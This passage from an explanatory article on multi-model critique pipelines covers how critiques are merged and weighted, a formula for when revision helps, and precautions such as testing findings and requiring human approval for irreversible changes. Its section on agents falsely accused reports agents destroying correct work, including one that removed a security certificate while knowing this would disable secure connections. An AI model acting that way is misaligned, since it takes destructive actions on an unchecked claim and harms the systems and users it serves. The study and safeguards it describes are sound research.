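- *Weighting by reliability* gives better critics more say. For independent critics who are right with probability *p*, the standard weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the fifth critic is right 95% of the time, its weight is 2.94. If the others are right 70% of the time, each has a weight of 0.85, and together they outvote it with 3.39. But these four made the same mistake, so counting them as four independent votes gives them too much weight.
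- *Free synthesis* has one model read all five reports and write a merged one. The model may notice that the fifth critic's calculation is better, but nothing forces it to check.
- *Tracing where arguments diverge* looks for the step at which the critics part ways. Four average the rates and one works out the hours, so the integrator has to judge only that choice. At 40 per hour, eight hours would have produced 320 samples, and there were only 240.

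Starting with every critic's findings is sensible if the integrator then tests each one. In Song's experiment, keeping only the findings that Claude and GPT-5.4 shared would have discarded 50 of the 85 planted errors they found between them. The aggregator in the ICLR pipeline followed a milder version of that rule, dropping suggestions that appeared in only one list unless they were essential.

Weights can also depend on the argument instead of the critic. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) split peer reviews into single opinions and have a model rate how specific, reasoned, justified and plausible each one is. When reviewers disagree about an aspect of a paper, poorly supported opinions count for less, but even the weakest keeps half its weight. They then adjust the weights for the quality of the whole review.

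Wang and colleagues scored the resulting meta-reviews by how many words they shared with those written by human area chairs. The score was 22.7 with equal weights, 23.1 when the weights reflected only the quality of the whole review, 27.4 when they reflected only the support for each opinion, and 27.9 when they reflected both. Nearly all the gain therefore came from judging individual points. However, shared wording is a poor measure of correctness, and Wang and colleagues warn that their method could underweight a lone reviewer who has found an important flaw.

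### Recovering a correct minority

AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues present in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), uses the last of the five methods. It chooses between several models' answers to a problem. It splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the models disagree. At each branching point, an auditing model receives the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each side, then chooses a side. The team trained the auditor on cases in which the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that a branch's popularity did not indicate whether it was right.

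The table shows how often each method chose the right answer when the majority was right and when only a minority was. AMC is a set of high-school competition problems.

| | School problems, majority right | School problems, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging whole solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
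| Model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The zeros for majority vote follow from how the team defined the cases. AgentAuditor's advantage over voting depends on how often the minority is correct. On the school problems, it overturned 2.7% of correct majorities and recovered 65.4% of correct minorities, so it beats voting if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The model that judged whole solutions would need about three correct minorities for every two correct majorities to beat voting.

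AgentAuditor beat voting by an average of about three percentage points. The models were small and are now old, and with the strongest one the gain on school problems was less than one point. The method cannot help when no model has found the right answer, including when every model makes the same mistake. If the fifth critic in the lab example had also averaged the rates, there would have been no branch to examine.

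### Structured or direct synthesis

Free synthesis is the easiest method to build, and adding structure has not clearly improved it. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of merging answers to 100 research questions from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. In the structured workflow, Grok 4.6 listed the claims, conflicts, calculations and sources in the three answers in one call, then wrote the final answer from that list in a second. In direct fusion, Grok read the three answers and wrote the final one in a single call.

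Another model graded the results against detailed marking criteria. The structured workflow averaged 70.98 points out of 100 and direct fusion 69.12. But the provider had returned two version labels for Grok. On the 68 questions where both methods ran under the same label, the structured workflow scored 1.69 points lower. These averages imply that it led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 questions, and it scored higher on 29 of them. Its overall lead therefore comes entirely from questions on which the two methods may have used different versions of Grok.

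Wu and colleagues made this split after seeing the data, and the labels don't prove that the models differed. The experiment doesn't show which method is better. The structured workflow also used about three times as many output tokens when merging, and its lead of 0.47 points over Claude Opus 5 alone could be due to chance.

Both methods tended to drop points that only one source had made. The merged answer almost always met a criterion that all three source answers had met, but when only one had met it, the structured workflow preserved it 51.1% of the time and direct fusion 43.7%. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate. The structured workflow saves its intermediate list, so a person can see whether a point disappeared during analysis or during writing.

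### Does the integrator weigh the critiques?

An integrator can reach the same verdict by weighing its critics' arguments or by counting how many critics take each side. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (November 2026), Xie, Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the input a senior model received from lower levels. In one test, eight models acted as area chairs and program chairs for 118 real ICLR submissions. For each one, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. The models also had access to the full paper.

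The program chairs followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of this was independent judgement, since the models disagreed with the conference 31% of the time when they saw only the paper. The reviews therefore explain about 17 of the 48 percentage points, and none of Claude Opus 5's 20. Removing the reviewers' scores hardly changed the result, which suggests that the models were responding to the reviews' arguments. When there were two detailed reviews on one side and two vague ones on the other, the models tended to side with the detailed reviews.

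The program chair, a second senior model, added little because it repeated the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Telling the models to judge the arguments independently lowered the rate at which they followed the majority to 28%. It also lowered the rate from 99% to 91% when the majority wrote in detail and agreed with the conference's decision.

The models handled errors better when they could look them up. When acting as judges in court cases, they repeated a false fact from a lawyer's argument in only 2.9% of rulings, though they may have remembered some of the cases. They were worse at preserving caveats. In reports on parliamentary inquiries, they left out both of the witness's stated limitations for 47% of the witness claims they cited. Human annotators disagreed widely about when this had happened, with rates from 14% to 85% on a sample, so the figure is more useful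 for comparing models than for estimating the true rate. An integrator could also drop a caveat from a critique, for example by turning "this step fails if the matrix is singular" into "this step fails".

A more active integrator checks what the critics claim. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of model reviewers with different priorities and a meta-reviewer that compares their claims with the paper and a summary of the literature. The meta-reviewer discards unsupported claims and weights the rest. Its verdict matched the conference's decision to accept or reject for 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, compared with 75.1% for a majority vote of the panel.

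The team did not test the meta-reviewer without its fact-checking, so the gain may have another cause. The meta-reviewer's accuracy also depended on the panel, falling from 74.8% with the three best reviewers to 61.2% when the team added a baseline reviewer.

### When revision improves accuracy

Even a well-merged list of findings can make the work worse if some of them are false. Suppose a share *a* of the work is correct at the start. The pipeline rejects a share *w* of the wrong work and a share *c* of the correct work. Revision fixes a share *f* of the rejected wrong work and breaks a share *b* of the rejected correct work. The wrong work makes up 1 − *a* of the total, so revision fixes (1 − *a*) · *w* · *f* and breaks *a* · *c* · *b*. The net change in accuracy is

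(1 − *a*) · *w* · *f* − *a* · *c* · *b*.

Suppose a critic reviews 100 programs, of which 80 are correct (*a* = 0.8). It rejects 60% of the wrong programs (*w* = 0.6) and 15% of the correct ones (*c* = 0.15), which is 12 of each. If revision fixes half of the rejected wrong programs and breaks half of the rejected correct ones (*f* = *b* = 0.5), it fixes six and breaks six. Accuracy is still 80% after 100 reviews and 24 revisions.

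With the same critic, revision would raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for a weaker generator that gets 60% right, but lower it by 3.75 points for a stronger one that gets 90% right. Upgrading the generator without changing the critic can therefore turn a helpful pipeline into a harmful one.

The formula also gives the precision a critic needs. Revision helps only if the share of rejections that are right is greater than *b*/(*f* + *b*), which is 50% in the example. If revision fixed only a fifth of the wrong programs and still broke half of the correct ones, the threshold would be 71%.

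### Critiques that the generator follows or ignores

Tanveer's September 2026 olympiad pilot provides all the terms of the formula. Both reviewers judged the same 100 solutions from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which revised each rejected answer once.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 |
| – then corrected | 9 | 12 |
| – then changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
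| – then left unchanged | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 |
| – then broken | 3 | 0 |
| Net change in correct answers | +6 | +12 |

The outside reviewer was clearly better at choosing which answers to reject, but the evidence that its critiques led to better repairs is weaker. Of the answers that the generator changed, 50% became correct after the outside reviewer's critiques and 26% after the generator's own. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. The two reviewers also rejected different sets of wrong answers, and one set may have been easier to fix.

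Self-review did far less damage than it could have because the generator ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections. If it had acted on all 18 and made each correct answer wrong, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, nine fewer than without review. In one of the three cases where it did act, the reviewer cited a theorem about the nine-point circle that did not apply, and the generator changed a correct answer of 17 to 7.

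Ignoring critiques is harmful too, because *f* depends on both whether the generator acts on a correct critique and whether it can repair the fault. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two designs for solving mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer wrote its comments in a separate advice field. In the other, models discussed a shared draft and had to approve it together. The separate reviewer's warnings were right more often (86% against 64%), but its correct critiques were much less likely to change the next draft, and that design did worse.

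Many attempted repairs fail. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested older models without extended reasoning and found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong, depending on the model, test and method. Most of these wrong answers replaced other wrong answers, which left accuracy the same. GPT-4.1's accuracy on competition problems rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over several rounds of debate, even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong.

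### Agents that damage correct work when falsely accused

Agents that edit files or run services can do more harm by obeying a false critique than a model that changes one answer. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which an agent had completed or inherited correct work and was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent could not access the facts needed to settle the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

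The agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in up to 60% with other models. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Agents were somewhat less likely to defend work they had just finished and verified than work they had inherited with saved evidence.

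Mao and colleagues then tested safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without safeguards, the agents damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. This fell to 13.2% with a written rule that they needed new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, and to 11.9% when destructive actions were blocked until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused all changes would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often these safeguards would block a justified correction.

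### Precautions in the revision loop

The revision formula shows what such precautions are worth. Suppose that testing each finding removes two thirds of the false rejections but also a tenth of the correct ones. Suppose also that a recheck after revision catches four fifths of the broken programs and restores the originals, but wrongly undoes a tenth of the successful fixes. For the 100 programs in the earlier example:

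| Precaution | *w* | *c* | *f* | *b* | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Test each finding | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +3.4 points |
| Recheck after revision | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 | +4.2 points |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | +4.5 points |

Either precaution makes the loop worthwhile. Using both adds little here, because each prevents much of the same damage.

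To make findings testable, the pipeline should require each critic to identify where the fault is, which requirement it violates, and what would demonstrate it, such as an input, a counterexample or a quoted passage. The pipeline can return a finding without such evidence to the critic. Deleting it would be risky, because a finding from only one critic may be correct even if that critic can't yet prove it.

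The generator also needs to be able to reject a critique and explain why, because otherwise it can only act on a false finding or silently ignore it. But neither the generator nor a model that is easily persuaded by its reply should make the final decision. In experiments by Sahu and colleagues, model reviewers agreed less with the conference's decisions after reading a rebuttal, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected.

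After a revision, the recheck should cover the fault that prompted it and everything that passed before.

Some conflicts remain because no available test can settle them or because they depend on what the researcher intended. The pipeline should send these to a person after a fixed number of rounds instead of continuing until one model changes its position. It should also get a person's approval before making any irreversible change, even if all the critics agree.

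People do not always settle disputes reliably. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether a model had found real mismatches between software and its documentation. On the 18 findings that all five decided, they were unanimous on only six, and their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A narrow question with the evidence attached is easier to answer. In the lab example, the person should see both calculations and decide whether "average rate" means total samples divided by total hours. When a wrong decision would have serious consequences, a second person should answer the same question without seeing the first answer.
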